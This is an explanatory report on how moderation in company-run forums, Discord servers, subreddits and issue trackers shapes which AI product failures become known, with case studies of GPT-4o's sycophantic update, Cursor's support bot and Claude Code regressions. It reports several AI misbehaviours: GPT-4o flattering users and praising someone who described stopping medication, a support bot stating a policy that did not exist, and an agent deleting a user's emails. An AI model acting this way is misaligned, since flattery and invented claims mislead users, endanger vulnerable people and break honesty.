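# How company moderation of user communities affects which AI failures become known

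## How do AI failures come to light, and who controls the places where users report them?

Companies that offer AI products to the public learn about many of the products' failures from users, because tests before release cover only the situations the testers thought of. Users report failures in web forums, on Discord (a group chat service), in subreddits (topic boards on Reddit), in the issue trackers where programmers log faults, and in messages to customer support. The company whose product failed often runs the place where the report appears or chooses its moderators, and moderators can hide posts. Journalists, researchers and regulators read the same places to find out how AI systems fail, so a company's moderation can affect what they learn.

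### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users. When one user asked in deliberately misspelled English what ChatGPT thought their IQ was, it estimated 130 to 145. VentureBeat (2025) collected this and similar exchanges from X and Reddit. Another user told the chatbot that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and it replied "That's incredibly powerful" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*).

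The most alarming exchange in circulation began with a message that VentureBeat presents as an example prompt by @AISafetyMemes, an account often critical of AI. The message was written as if by someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family because of radio signals coming through the walls, and the chatbot praised their strength. The exchange is good evidence of how the model would respond to a person in that state, but it doesn't show that such a person had written to it.

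According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday 28 April, four days after the first users received the update, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already conceded the problem on the Friday, when he agreed with a user on X who found the model "very yes-man like", according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025).

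OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback. The longer post said that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in tests on prepared prompts, and users seemed to like it in the A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers had remarked that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the other results were good.

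Users caught in a weekend what an A/B test on users had missed. Nolan quotes a guess by the journalist Kelsey Piper that people prefer flattering answers in a side-by-side comparison but find them grating once they are everywhere. That fits what OpenAI has published. Users rate answers one at a time, so ratings can miss a problem that people notice and complain about after seeing many answers.

The four-day figure makes discovery look faster than it was. On 22 April, two days before the rollout, Crouse (2025) reported in *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* that an update of 27 March had already made ChatGPT too eager to please, and pointed to Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes. The rollback restored a late-March version that was itself sycophantic, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based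 on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Counting from the March update, complaints had been accumulating for about a month before OpenAI acted, and the rollback removed only the most extreme form of the behaviour. In August, OpenAI replaced the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating.

### From one complaint to a pattern

OpenAI both built the model behind ChatGPT and ran the product, but many companies offer products that use another company's model. A *deployer* is the company that offers an AI product to users, whether or not it built the model. The code editor Cursor, for example, gives its users access to Claude, a model made by Anthropic. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a shared reporting form, uses this example to explain why developers need to know how a user reached the model before they can fix a fault.

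A *failure report* is a user's account, public or private, of an AI product behaving wrongly. Longpre and colleagues distinguish between flaws and incidents, and a report may describe either. A *flaw* is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An *incident* is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. GPT-4o's sycophancy was a flaw from the moment of release. Since OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, the first fawning reply to a real user counted as an incident, even if it did the user no harm.

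When the same kind of failure recurs across users, so that it points to a common cause and away from chance or misuse, it forms a *failure pattern*. One report rarely establishes that, and Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, shows why. In March and April 2026 users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes:

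- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning that the model does before it answers.
- On 26 March it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn.
- On 16 April it instructed the model to be brief. One of its tests later showed a 3% drop in performance from that line.

If a user in early April reported that Claude Code kept forgetting why it made an edit, the cause could have been the idle-session bug, the lower reasoning setting, a badly worded request, or chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same request. A colleague who never left a session idle could have tried the same task and found nothing wrong. Another user's complaint that their usage allowance was draining too fast would have sounded like a billing matter, but Anthropic believes the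 idle-session bug caused this too, by repeatedly making the system reprocess text that it would otherwise have held in a cache. The wording of a complaint therefore didn't reliably show its cause, and two users who both wrote "Claude got dumber" may have hit different faults.

Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Its staff's own use of the product and its tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments hid the idle-session bug from its engineers. It eventually credited users who had sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples online. The detail in these reports helped identify the problems, as did the chance to compare many of them.

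The number of posts can also overstate the number of failures. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched posts on X for cases of AI systems acting against their users' wishes, found 112 posts about a single event, in which the AI agent OpenClaw deleted a user's emails.

### The routes by which a failure becomes known

A company's monitoring can miss failures it was not set up to look for, though it should be the quickest way to find them because the company's own servers handle the conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress. After August, the company checked a statistical sample and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Privacy rules also limit what engineers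 may read. In *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that, during an earlier run of faults in 2025, its tests had missed what users were reporting and its privacy controls restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

A *support ticket* is a report to the deployer that other users cannot see. Emails to a company are similarly private. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a run of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked his lieutenants to look into it, but the public did not know about the emails until journalists asked. Support channels can also fail, and users then complain elsewhere. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a catalogue of AI harms that draws on social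 media commentary, has a category for people whom automated support systems keep from reaching a human.

Public discussion happens in two kinds of community. An *official community* is a forum, Discord server, subreddit or issue tracker that the deployer runs or whose moderators it appoints. An *independent community* is one where the deployer has no say over moderation. Users can easily carry reports from one to the other. During the GPT-4o weekend, for example, a user opened the thread *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?* on OpenAI's forum and pasted in the titles of top-ranking Reddit posts, including one that called the new version "the most misaligned model ever released".

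Journalists pick up what users post and can add their own reporting. Fortune (2026) covered the Claude Code complaints on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic published its findings. The New York Times uncovered nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. Incident databases, which collect records of AI failures from many companies, rely on such coverage. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes entries in two of these databases on the suicide of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user and the lawsuit that followed.

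Courts and regulators are slow, but they can obtain documents that forum readers never see. After the boy's parents sued in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In June 2026, nearly fourteen months after the rollback, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for records on sycophancy, child safety and other matters, as Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported.

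Several of these later routes draw on public posts. Reporters looking for cases, and lawyers looking for other people with the same complaint, often start by searching those posts, so it matters who can remove them.

### Who can remove a report, and who would notice

The table shows how the common venues usually work. *Removal* here means any act that stops others from reading a published post, including deletion and hiding. On most of these platforms, authors can also delete their own posts, so a missing post does not necessarily mean it was moderated.

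| Venue | Who can remove a post | Who can see that it is gone | Can a search engine find posts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company forum | The deployer's staff and the moderators it appoints | Staff; other people only if they kept a link or remember the post | Yes, if the forum is public |
| Company's Discord server | The deployer's moderators; Discord | Members with permission to view the moderation log | No |
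| Company-run subreddit | Moderators whom the deployer appoints; Reddit | Moderators, and anyone who opens the direct link and finds a notice in place of the text | Yes, though the text leaves the live page on removal |
| Volunteer-run subreddit | Volunteer moderators; Reddit | Moderators, and anyone who opens the direct link and finds a notice in place of the text | Yes, though the text leaves the live page on removal |
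| GitHub issue tracker | The project's administrators, usually the deployer's staff; GitHub | Anyone who opens the link and finds a deletion notice | Yes, if the project is public |
| App-store reviews | Apple or Google; the deployer can only reply or flag a review | The store; there is no public record | Only the few that the store shows on the web |
| X | X; the deployer can hide replies to its own posts but cannot delete them | Anyone who opens the link, if X leaves a notice; hidden replies stay readable behind a button | Some |

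Staff on company forums can hide a topic without deleting it by *unlisting* it, which removes it from the forum's lists and search but leaves its direct link working. On Discourse, the software that OpenAI and many other companies use for their forums, ordinary users can then reach the topic only through that link, according to the replies to a question from Mahler (2017) on the software's support site. According to a second thread there, *Unlisted topics*, people may still find the topic through Google if Google indexed the page before staff unlisted it.

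Discord leaves the least for an outsider to find. Discord's guide to permissions explains that nobody can edit or delete entries in a server's moderation log, but only people with a particular permission can open it. The log records that a moderator deleted a message but doesn't keep the text, as users point out in *Let Server managers see deleted messages in audit log*, a request on the company's support site. Some servers add a bot that saves the text. Without one, a researcher who arrives a month later can't recover a deleted report or learn that it existed.

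GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code, has public trackers for reporting problems. These are searchable, and deletions leave a trace, even where the deployer holds all the moderating power. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code directs users who have memory problems with the tool to a GitHub tracker that the company owns.

### Removal, intent to hide, and delayed discovery

A company that controls a venue could suppress reports there, but control alone doesn't show that it did. *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?* remained readable on OpenAI's forum, as did a later thread, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, in which a user rejects the company's explanation, writing "That's manipulation." These threads rule out a blanket policy of deleting criticism, but moderators may still have removed other posts, since readers see only what survived. Allegations of suppression usually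 combine three claims that need different evidence.

An archived copy, a screenshot, a deletion notice or a moderation log can show that moderators removed a post, as long as one can also rule out that the author deleted it.

Moderators delete posts for many reasons, so a deletion alone does not show intent to hide a failure. In *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?* one participant kept pasting in long, ChatGPT-written defences of the new model while others begged for the spam to stop. A moderator who deleted those posts as spam would have removed clear examples of the failure without intending to hide it. Evidence of intent would have to come from internal messages, or from moderators who apply a rule to complaints but not to praise. Users infer intent from much less. In a second article, Fortune (2026) quotes a Claude Code user who wrote that Anthropic "gaslit users and pretended nothing was wrong".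 Anthropic says it could not reproduce the faults at first. The company is an interested party, but its account would also explain the silence, and an outsider cannot tell from the silence alone which explanation is right.

The claim that removing a post delayed a failure's discovery implies that the failure would have been discovered sooner if the post had stayed up. Supporting that claim requires knowing when the post was removed, when the same failure appeared elsewhere, and when the deployer acted. The claim must also specify whose discovery was delayed. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal chat channel about the April version's sycophancy before the public had used that version. Deleting users' posts about the sycophancy could therefore have delayed the public's discovery without delaying the company's.

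The GPT-4o case also shows that discovery can be slow even when no posts are removed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the slow response to what OpenAI measured and searched for, not to deleted posts. When posts are removed, the motive doesn't determine whether discovery is delayed. A spam filter that removes the only reproducible example of a fault may delay its discovery even though nobody meant to hide anything, while a moderator who deletes complaints out of embarrassment may cause no delay if the same screenshots are already on X.

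## What can a moderator do to a failure report?

Moderators can delete a report, block it before anyone reads it, rule its subject off-topic, move it into another thread, close it to replies or remove it from search. Programs often do this moderation. According to Reddit, moderators on the site removed more than 81 million posts and comments in the second half of 2025, and automated tools handled 68.6% of those removals.

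### Before anyone reads the report

Keyword filters act first. Discord's filter, AutoMod, checks every message against the moderators' list of words before posting it. Moderators choose whether AutoMod blocks a matching message, alerts them in a private channel, or gives the sender a "timeout", which temporarily stops the sender from posting. Only the sender sees the notice that a message was blocked, so other members and outsiders can't tell that anything is missing.

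A screenshot in Discord's *Meet Your Newest Community Moderator* shows that AutoMod's alert to moderators includes the blocked message. If a deployer's filter caught a failure report, the deployer's moderators could still read it, but other users with the same problem could not. Each server chooses which words to filter, and one of Discord's examples is a coffee server that catches "expresso". But AutoMod matches spelling, and users describe the same fault in many different words, so a filter would work poorly against failure reports in general and better against a fixed name or slogan.

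Reddit's equivalent, Automoderator, also searches for words and patterns. A newer Reddit tool, Rules Hub, uses large language models to judge whether a post breaks the "intent" of a subreddit's rule, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). Moderators write the rules and decide whether the system removes a suspected violation automatically or sends it to them for review. They can try a rule on old posts first and check a log of the system's decisions later. Reddit tested the tool in more than 700 communities, and says it isn't ready to replace the existing systems in larger or more complicated ones. A language model could apply a rule against "low-effort complaints" to every new post, which a word list couldn't do. Such a rule could catch real failure reports, because many are short and badly explained.

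Scope rules are also meant to apply before a user posts. OpenAI's developer forum has used a disclaimer for new topics, and one user left a copy of it in the thread *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*. It limits the forum to developers who want to discuss OpenAI's developer tools. According to the disclaimer, moderators will hide topics about ChatGPT's voice mode, plans or interface, and the author's account "may be silenced or suspended". Users of that forum at least know the rule, while a user of Apple's developer forum whose posts had disappeared had to ask for a list of what triggers moderation. An Apple employee replied in *How can I get details on moderation removals?* that there was no specific list, only the forum's general rules.

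### After the report is up

On Discourse, ordinary users can hide a post by flagging it, before any moderator has looked at it. Flags from three users with basic standing are typically enough, according to Discourse. The poster gets a private message and can restore the post by editing it; otherwise, the software deletes it after 30 days. Long-standing members have more power over newcomers' posts. On Mozilla's forum, which runs on Discourse, one spam flag from such a member immediately hides a new user's post. People who register to report a fault are new users, so their reports are the easiest to hide.

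When many posts concern one subject, moderators often direct them all into a single thread, called a *megathread*. Discourse lets moderators move existing posts and leaves a link to the new thread in the old one. Reddit has no such function, so its moderators usually remove the separate posts and ask the authors to comment in the megathread, which some won't do. The reports that reach the megathread lose their titles, which makes them harder to search for and to count later.

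*Locking* leaves a thread readable but stops most people from adding to it. According to GitHub's *Locking conversations*, the site records a lock in the thread's public timeline, along with a reason if the moderator gave one, but hides the moderator's name from outsiders. Anyone can search for locked issues. The first report stays intact, but the next user who encounters the same fault can't confirm it there, even with a thumbs-up, because GitHub turns off reactions too. This can make failure patterns harder to recognise, because people find them by comparing reports.

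*Closing* an issue on GitHub is a milder and more routine step. Developers close issues when they have fixed a fault, decided not to fix it, or found that an earlier issue covers it. GitHub notifies the author, and people can normally still comment. However, the tracker shows only open issues by default, so a reader who doesn't change the setting will miss the faults that the deployer has declined to fix.

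Discourse uses "closing" for what GitHub calls locking. A closed topic stays readable and still appears in the forum's lists and search results, but ordinary users can no longer move it back to the top by replying. Moderators can put a timer on one topic or on a whole category, as *Automoderation within Discourse* explains. One detailed report on OpenAI's forum, *Hello OpenAI team and fellow users*, closed automatically after 20 hours. The user who posted it, who has cerebral palsy, wrote that GPT-4o had begun to ignore their gender settings and that replies which used to take 3–5 seconds now took 15–30. They had tried several networks and browsers. The topic got two replies, both about whether ChatGPT had written the complaint, and closed before anyone had confirmed or disputed the fault. The closing notice doesn't show whether a moderator set the timer for this topic or the whole category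 had one.

Unlisting makes a Discourse topic much harder to find. According to Discourse's *Understanding closed, unlisted, and archived topics*, the topic also drops out of the emails that summarise new posts for members, and search engines can no longer index it. The author can still open the topic and see a notice there. The few users with the highest trust level can list every unlisted topic by adding a short code to the forum's address, according to participants in *Unlisted topics*, who use OpenAI's forum as their example.

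Deletion leaves different traces on each platform:

- **Discourse** staff can still list deleted topics and look them up in a log, according to a reply in *How can I soft-delete a topic?*. The company therefore keeps a copy that the public has lost.
- **GitHub** deletes issues permanently. GitHub's *Deleting an issue*, a guide to the version that companies host themselves, warns that collaborators get no notification. Even without the old link, an outsider can spot a missing number, because GitHub numbers issues in sequence.
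- **Reddit** leaves readers only a short notice, while moderators can still read the text of a removed comment unless the author deletes it, as *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) describes.

Reddit used to leave much more of a removed post visible. The Markup's *The Shadows of Removed Posts Are Hiding in Plain Sight on Reddit* (2021) found that anyone with the address could still see the images and links in removed posts. Where moderators had explained a removal in a public comment, their comment histories showed what they had removed and why. In 2026 Reddit moved to hide more content from visitors who haven't logged in, as a defence against automated copying, according to Social Media Today.

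When a moderator removes a Reddit post, the user who wrote it may not find out. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, explain that Reddit did not notify users of removals automatically and that most subreddits chose not to either. Logged-in users could still see the post on their own profile page, so they would discover the removal only if they looked for the post in the subreddit and noticed it was missing. Until then, a user who had reported a fault could reasonably think that other people weren't interested.

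### The complaint on OpenAI's forum

In an undated topic on OpenAI's forum, *Why is OpenAI Community quietly unlisting legitimate technical feedback?*, a user complained that administrators were unlisting posts about ChatGPT's failures, many of which contained "detailed breakdowns of specific failure modes". The user then added that the forum had automatically unlisted the complaint too, and later that it would be deleted in 24 hours. According to an automatic reply, the post appeared to be off-topic for a developer forum, and "The ChatGPT team doesn't monitor this forum." The reply directed the user to OpenAI's Discord server for discussion and to the support page for help, and explained how to ask for a review.

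The automatic reply shows that the forum's software had classed the post as off-topic, so the unlisting is easy to believe. The only evidence for the scheduled deletion is the user's word, and the user did not say whether it went ahead. The larger allegation has less evidence, because the post names none of the other unlisted topics and nobody can check whether they held useful failure reports. The post is about the moderation and does not report a fault in ChatGPT itself.

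The scope rule could explain the moderators' actions without any wish to hide failures, since it excludes praise for the ChatGPT app as well as complaints. OpenAI's moderators did not enforce it consistently. A user who appears to be the same person told the story again in *Catastrophic Failures of ChatGpt that's creating major problems for users*, and that thread stayed readable. It includes a report that edited messages in the Android app had kept reverting to their old wording since 20 July 2025, even though the user had the latest version. Another participant explained that the moderators were volunteers and that OpenAI was phasing out the forum's ChatGPT category. A company that wanted to purge failure reports would probably not have overlooked a long thread with "Catastrophic Failures" in its title. Neither thread shows whether moderators treated praise for the app more leniently.

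If the automatic reply is accurate, the ChatGPT team wasn't reading the forum, so unlisting a report could not have delayed the team's discovery of it. But unlisting could have made the report harder for other users and outside researchers to find. A user who followed the automatic reply's advice would have moved their report from a forum that outsiders can search to a Discord server or support queue that outsiders can't. The scope rule can hide reports from outsiders in this way even if every moderator applies it in good faith.

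### Bans, locked servers and "Microslop"

Moderators can also act against the person who wrote the report. On Discourse, *silencing* an account stops it from posting, and *suspending* it stops the person from logging in, according to *How to be a forum moderator*. Neither necessarily removes what the person has already written. A ban on Discord removes the person from the server and lets the moderator delete up to the past seven days of their messages, so banning someone for rudeness can also delete a useful failure report.

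As a last resort, moderators can lock an entire server, as Microsoft did in March 2026 with the official Discord server for Copilot, its AI assistant. The site Windows Latest had noticed that a filter on the server was blocking "Microslop", a nickname that mocks the company's push to put AI into its products. Only the sender saw the notice that the message contained an inappropriate phrase. After the site publicised the filter on X, users tried variations, and "Microsl0p", with a zero, got through. Moderators stopped some accounts that had used the word from posting, then hid the message history and turned off posting for many users.

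Press reports differ on how far the lock went. PC Gamer's *Microsoft banned the word 'Microslop' in its Copilot Discord server* describes a visit when people were posting freely again, mostly jokes about the ban. When Kotaku (2026) later tried to join, the server had paused new invitations. Kotaku also described the message history as "reportedly" wiped, while Windows Latest described it as hidden, which moderators can reverse.

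Microsoft told all three outlets that spammers had been filling the server with "walls of text" and other harmful material unrelated to Copilot. It said it had responded by adding temporary filters for certain terms, then locking the server while it worked on better protection. On this account the spam came before the filter, but Windows Latest saw the filter first and the flood of variations afterwards. Both could be true if a smaller wave prompted the filter and news of the filter brought a larger one. Kotaku thought the first wave probably came from a popular post on X on 28 February that insulted Microsoft over the Windows taskbar. The server's moderation log would show the order of events, but only its moderators can read it.

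"Microslop" is an insult, not a failure report. A user could have reported that Copilot had garbled a document without using the word, and none of the three outlets found that the filter had blocked a description of a fault. The lock, however, kept affected users from posting anything while it lasted, including reports of faults, and the hidden history would have included any earlier reports.

### Good reasons to remove a report

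Most moderation has nothing to do with hiding failures. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) used keywords to sort the reasons for removals across many subreddits. Moderators had removed 5,162 posts as low-quality or too thinly explained and 1,238 for containing non-standard characters, but only 189 as harmful or malicious. Another 8,129 were removed as "prohibited content", which means whatever a given subreddit forbids. These are ordinary housekeeping rules, but a failure report can easily break one. For example, a post that says only "It got much worse this week" may be true but is thinly explained.

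Spam buries failure reports, and harassment drives people away, including those with failures to report. A user may complain about a fault and attack a named employee in the same post. Moderators on most platforms can't delete only the abuse, so they have to remove the whole post or ask the author to edit it.

Private data is a particular problem with AI products because the best evidence of a failure is often the conversation itself. A full transcript may contain a patient's details, a password or a colleague's name, and the people affected may not have agreed to its being posted. A moderator who removes a transcript can preserve some of the evidence by asking for a redacted version or passing the original privately to someone who can act on it. Other material is illegal to publish. If an image generator produces sexual images of a child, moderators must take them down, however clearly they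 demonstrate the fault.

A GitHub moderator who closes a duplicate report can link it to the first one, so that readers of either can find the other. Deleting the duplicate would tidy the tracker just as well, but it would remove the evidence that a second person had the same problem.

Moderators face a harder choice when users are in crisis. In the thread about the loss of GPT-4o, a carer with no friends or family wrote that the update had "stripped away my lifeline". Another participant had already advised anyone thinking of self-harm to seek trained help, but someone else posted a message that GPT-5 had composed for grieving users, which included the line "I'm still here." A moderator could reasonably decide that a distressed person should not be getting such replies from strangers, hide the thread and contact the author privately. But that would also hide evidence of how deeply some people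 had come to depend on the product.

A company may have a good reason to remove a report that also embarrasses it. The Markup's investigation began with Collin Williams, a volunteer moderator who noticed that posts he had removed were still visible through his comment history. The Markup then found the same fault in other subreddits, where the visible images included some that moderators had removed for appearing to sexualise minors. In September 2021 Williams told Reddit privately, and an employee promised to take a look. About a month later Williams posted a public warning in a subreddit that Reddit runs for moderators, and Reddit's staff removed it. Readers could have used the post to find the removed images, which is a strong reason to take it down. But the post also revealed a fault that Reddit had known about for a month and that still existed when The Markup published its article in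 December. Reddit did not answer The Markup's questions, so its motive remains unknown.

### Fear, friction and flooding

These tools can be sorted by their effect on readers and authors, using three mechanisms from *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts's study of how the Chinese government controls information online. *Fear* deters people from writing or reading something because they expect punishment. *Friction* makes information slower or more laborious to reach. *Flooding* surrounds unwelcome information with so much other material that people overlook it. Because friction and flooding can work on people who never notice them, while fear requires people to know about the threat, Roberts thinks governments use the first two on the general public and reserve fear mostly for journalists, activists and other prominent critics.

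Most of the moderation tools create friction. Unlisting is almost a pure example, since anyone with the link can read the topic but few people have it. Locks and megathreads make it harder to add a report, and a scope rule means the author has to start again elsewhere. Roberts treats deletion as friction too, because a determined reader can often find the same information elsewhere. On a company's forum, that is possible only if someone also posted the report somewhere else. If a keyword filter blocks the only copy, the public can't find the report at all.

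Bans, timeouts and the warning in OpenAI's disclaimer rely on fear of punishment, but the punishment is mild. A forum moderator can take away an account but can't imprison a critic, as a government can, and the user can go to X or an independent subreddit the same afternoon. In the Copilot server, the threat of a ban seems to have encouraged people to test the filter. A ban would be a stronger deterrent if it also cut off access to the product, but OpenAI's disclaimer doesn't threaten that.

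People can also stop reporting for reasons other than fear. Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Over a third (37%) did not understand why, and 29% expressed some frustration. One wrote, "I feel sad that my effort in making that post was for nothing". Users who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. The survey can't prove that explanations cause people to return, and it covered Reddit in general, not company forums. Still, the results suggest that moderators who remove a report without explanation may also lose the author's next report, an effect that Roberts's categories don't quite capture.

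A larger difference is that Roberts describes a government that deliberately restricts information across a whole country, while a company controls a few venues, where much of the friction comes from volunteers and timers meant to keep a forum tidy. The three mechanisms can therefore help predict what a tool will do to a failure report, but they can't establish why a moderator used it.

Flooding fits least well, because in Roberts's account the censor produces the flood, while in the documented cases on company forums users did. One participant in the GPT-4o discussion of April 2025 pasted in long defences of the model that ChatGPT had written, and critics filled the Copilot server with variations on an insult. With chatbots, producing such text takes almost no effort. Removing these posts makes the failure reports among them easier to find.

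## What happened when users of AI apps reported failures in public?

In April 2025 moderators removed a Reddit thread in which users of the code editor Cursor were comparing their experiences of a failure, and the company corrected the failure within hours. A year later a user filed a far more detailed report about Claude Code on Anthropic's GitHub tracker. That report stayed readable, but Anthropic took three weeks to publish a full explanation. The difference came from how hard the failures were to diagnose and had little to do with moderation. Cursor's staff could quickly check whether the company had a certain policy, while Anthropic's engineers had to work out why a program whose behavior varies from run to run had become somewhat worse.

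### Cursor's one-device policy

In April 2025 some Cursor users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. A Reddit user called BrokenToasterOven asked customer support about it and got an email from "Sam", an AI bot. The email described "one device per subscription" as "a core security feature", according to eWeek, but Cursor had no such policy.

The user posted about the email on r/cursor, the product's subreddit, and on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers where Cursor has no say over moderation. Readers took the email as official. Several said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and the poster said their workplace was dropping Cursor too. Moderators then locked the Reddit thread and removed the post. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua attributes the removal to r/cursor's moderators, which rules out deletion by the author.

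About three hours later Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, replied on Reddit. "We have no such policy," he wrote, and blamed "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". On Hacker News he added that the company had refunded the user and now labelled AI-written support emails. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces both statements from a report in The Register. Truell didn't mention the removed post in the passages quoted there.

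The post had described two separate failures. The logouts came from an ordinary software bug, a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. On slow connections, it created extra sessions that nobody had asked for. The invented policy was the AI failure, and it helped to conceal the bug, because a user who believed Sam had no reason to report a fault. Users also had little reason to doubt Sam, because Cursor had not told them that Sam was a bot, as the AI adviser Cassie Kozyrkov complained in a post quoted in *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025).

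### Who removed the thread, and why

Cursor's employees now make up most of r/cursor's moderators, which makes it an official community today. *How A Branded Subreddit Helps Cursor Own BoFu Discussions*, a study of the subreddit in about mid-2026 by the marketing agency Foundation Labs, counts over 25 moderators, including a founding engineer, several community engineers and a head of community. But that list dates from a year after the thread was removed, so it can't show who removed it. An employee may have done it, or a volunteer who has since left.

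The reason is also unclear. Two of the subreddit's current rules could apply, if they existed at the time. Under one, specific criticism is welcome but moderators can remove vague venting. Cursor's own forum has a similar rule, headed "No Rants". But BrokenToasterOven made a specific claim that an engineer could test, that logging in on one machine "immediately invalidates the session on any other machine".

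The other rule lets moderators remove inaccurate claims about pricing, performance or competitors. The one-device policy was roughly such a claim, and people were cancelling their subscriptions over it, so a moderator may have wanted to stop a false rumour. But the rumour had come from Cursor's own support address, and customers could use the thread to check whether others had received the same email. Pinning a correction to the top of the thread would have stopped the rumour and kept the evidence. Embarrassment would explain the removal equally well, and only the moderators know the actual reason.

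Whatever the motive, the removal can't have delayed Cursor's discovery of the bot's mistake by more than a few hours, since Truell had replied by then. It also did little to keep the public from learning of the mistake, because the discussion on Hacker News continued and Goldman's article for Fortune appeared on 19 April, in the same week as the original post.

Goldman's article doesn't mention the removal, and neither does *Incident 1039*, the case's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The entry lists her article and two other press reports. It dates the incident to 19 April, the day her article appeared, although she writes that the story began earlier that week. A researcher who used the entry to measure how quickly users exposed the failure would start from the wrong date and wouldn't learn that moderators had intervened.

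### The same bug on Cursor's own forum

Cursor also runs a forum on its website, and complaints about the logouts stayed up there. In the thread *Auto logout frequently*, a user wrote that the problem had begun about a week earlier, and many others replied that they had it too. One asked, "Is Cursor crazy?" Another accused the company of disrespecting users by not stating the restriction when it sold the subscription.

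These users produced better evidence about the bug than the Reddit post did. They found that a single login created one session in version 0.48.7 but more than ten in 0.48.9, which pushed out the earlier ones. They weren't sure about 0.48.8. They also found that two windows open on the same computer could log each other out, so account sharing couldn't be the cause. In a separate thread, *Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In*, a user saw more than ten sessions in their account settings after one fresh login. All of this fits the race condition that the company later found.

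However, two forum replies cast some doubt on Truell's statement that Cursor had no such policy. In *Auto logout frequently*, someone writing for the company as "we" agreed that "you can only use Cursor on one machine at a time" and promised a fix within 24 hours. In *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously*, a user was told that owning two devices was fine, but that if they used both at once, "our system might see this as abuse" and log them out of one.

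Both replies appear to come from staff. They are compatible with Truell's assurance that customers could use Cursor on multiple machines, if he did not mean at the same time. The bot's rule was stricter, allowing only one device per subscription. The bot may therefore have exaggerated a real restriction rather than invented one, although the source of its answer isn't known. A moderator who read the Reddit post that day may not have been sure that the policy was false.

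Some complaints on the forum were harder to find. In *My Recent Post about slow requests disappeared*, a user asked why their post had vanished from both the list of topics and the search results, and whether this was a bug or moderation. Someone else replied that the forum had been full of dissatisfied messages, which disappeared "From one day to the next". Both accounts sound like unlisting, and the user still had a link to the post. But the second person was describing an impression, and a change in how the forum sorts topics could also have produced it. Nobody in the exchange had a moderation log or a count of posts from before and after the messages disappeared.

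According to Foundation Labs, Cursor has a commercial reason to leave criticism up. Posts from r/cursor appear in Google's results for 482 search terms, and many of the people searching want to know what the product costs. If moderators deleted a popular thread called "Cursor pricing sucks", Google would send those people to another page, perhaps a competitor's, where Cursor's employees couldn't answer. The thread is still up, though moderators have removed a few comments from it.

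The agency sells Reddit marketing, so it has an interest in presenting a company-run subreddit as a success. But it also reports that the reply with the most votes in a thread about a billing dispute alleged that moderators employed by Cursor quietly remove critical posts. The agency did not establish whether this was true. Its argument about search results applies best to old complaints about price, which buyers look up for months. A new failure report has no search ranking yet, so a moderator who removes it in the first hour loses none.

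### Three faults in Claude Code

The complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026 were much harder to check. The three changes that Anthropic eventually blamed were all in the software around the models and not in the models themselves:

| Change | Start | Fix | Models affected | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
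| Bug that kept clearing old reasoning in sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude forgot, repeated itself and chose odd tools |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Code got worse |

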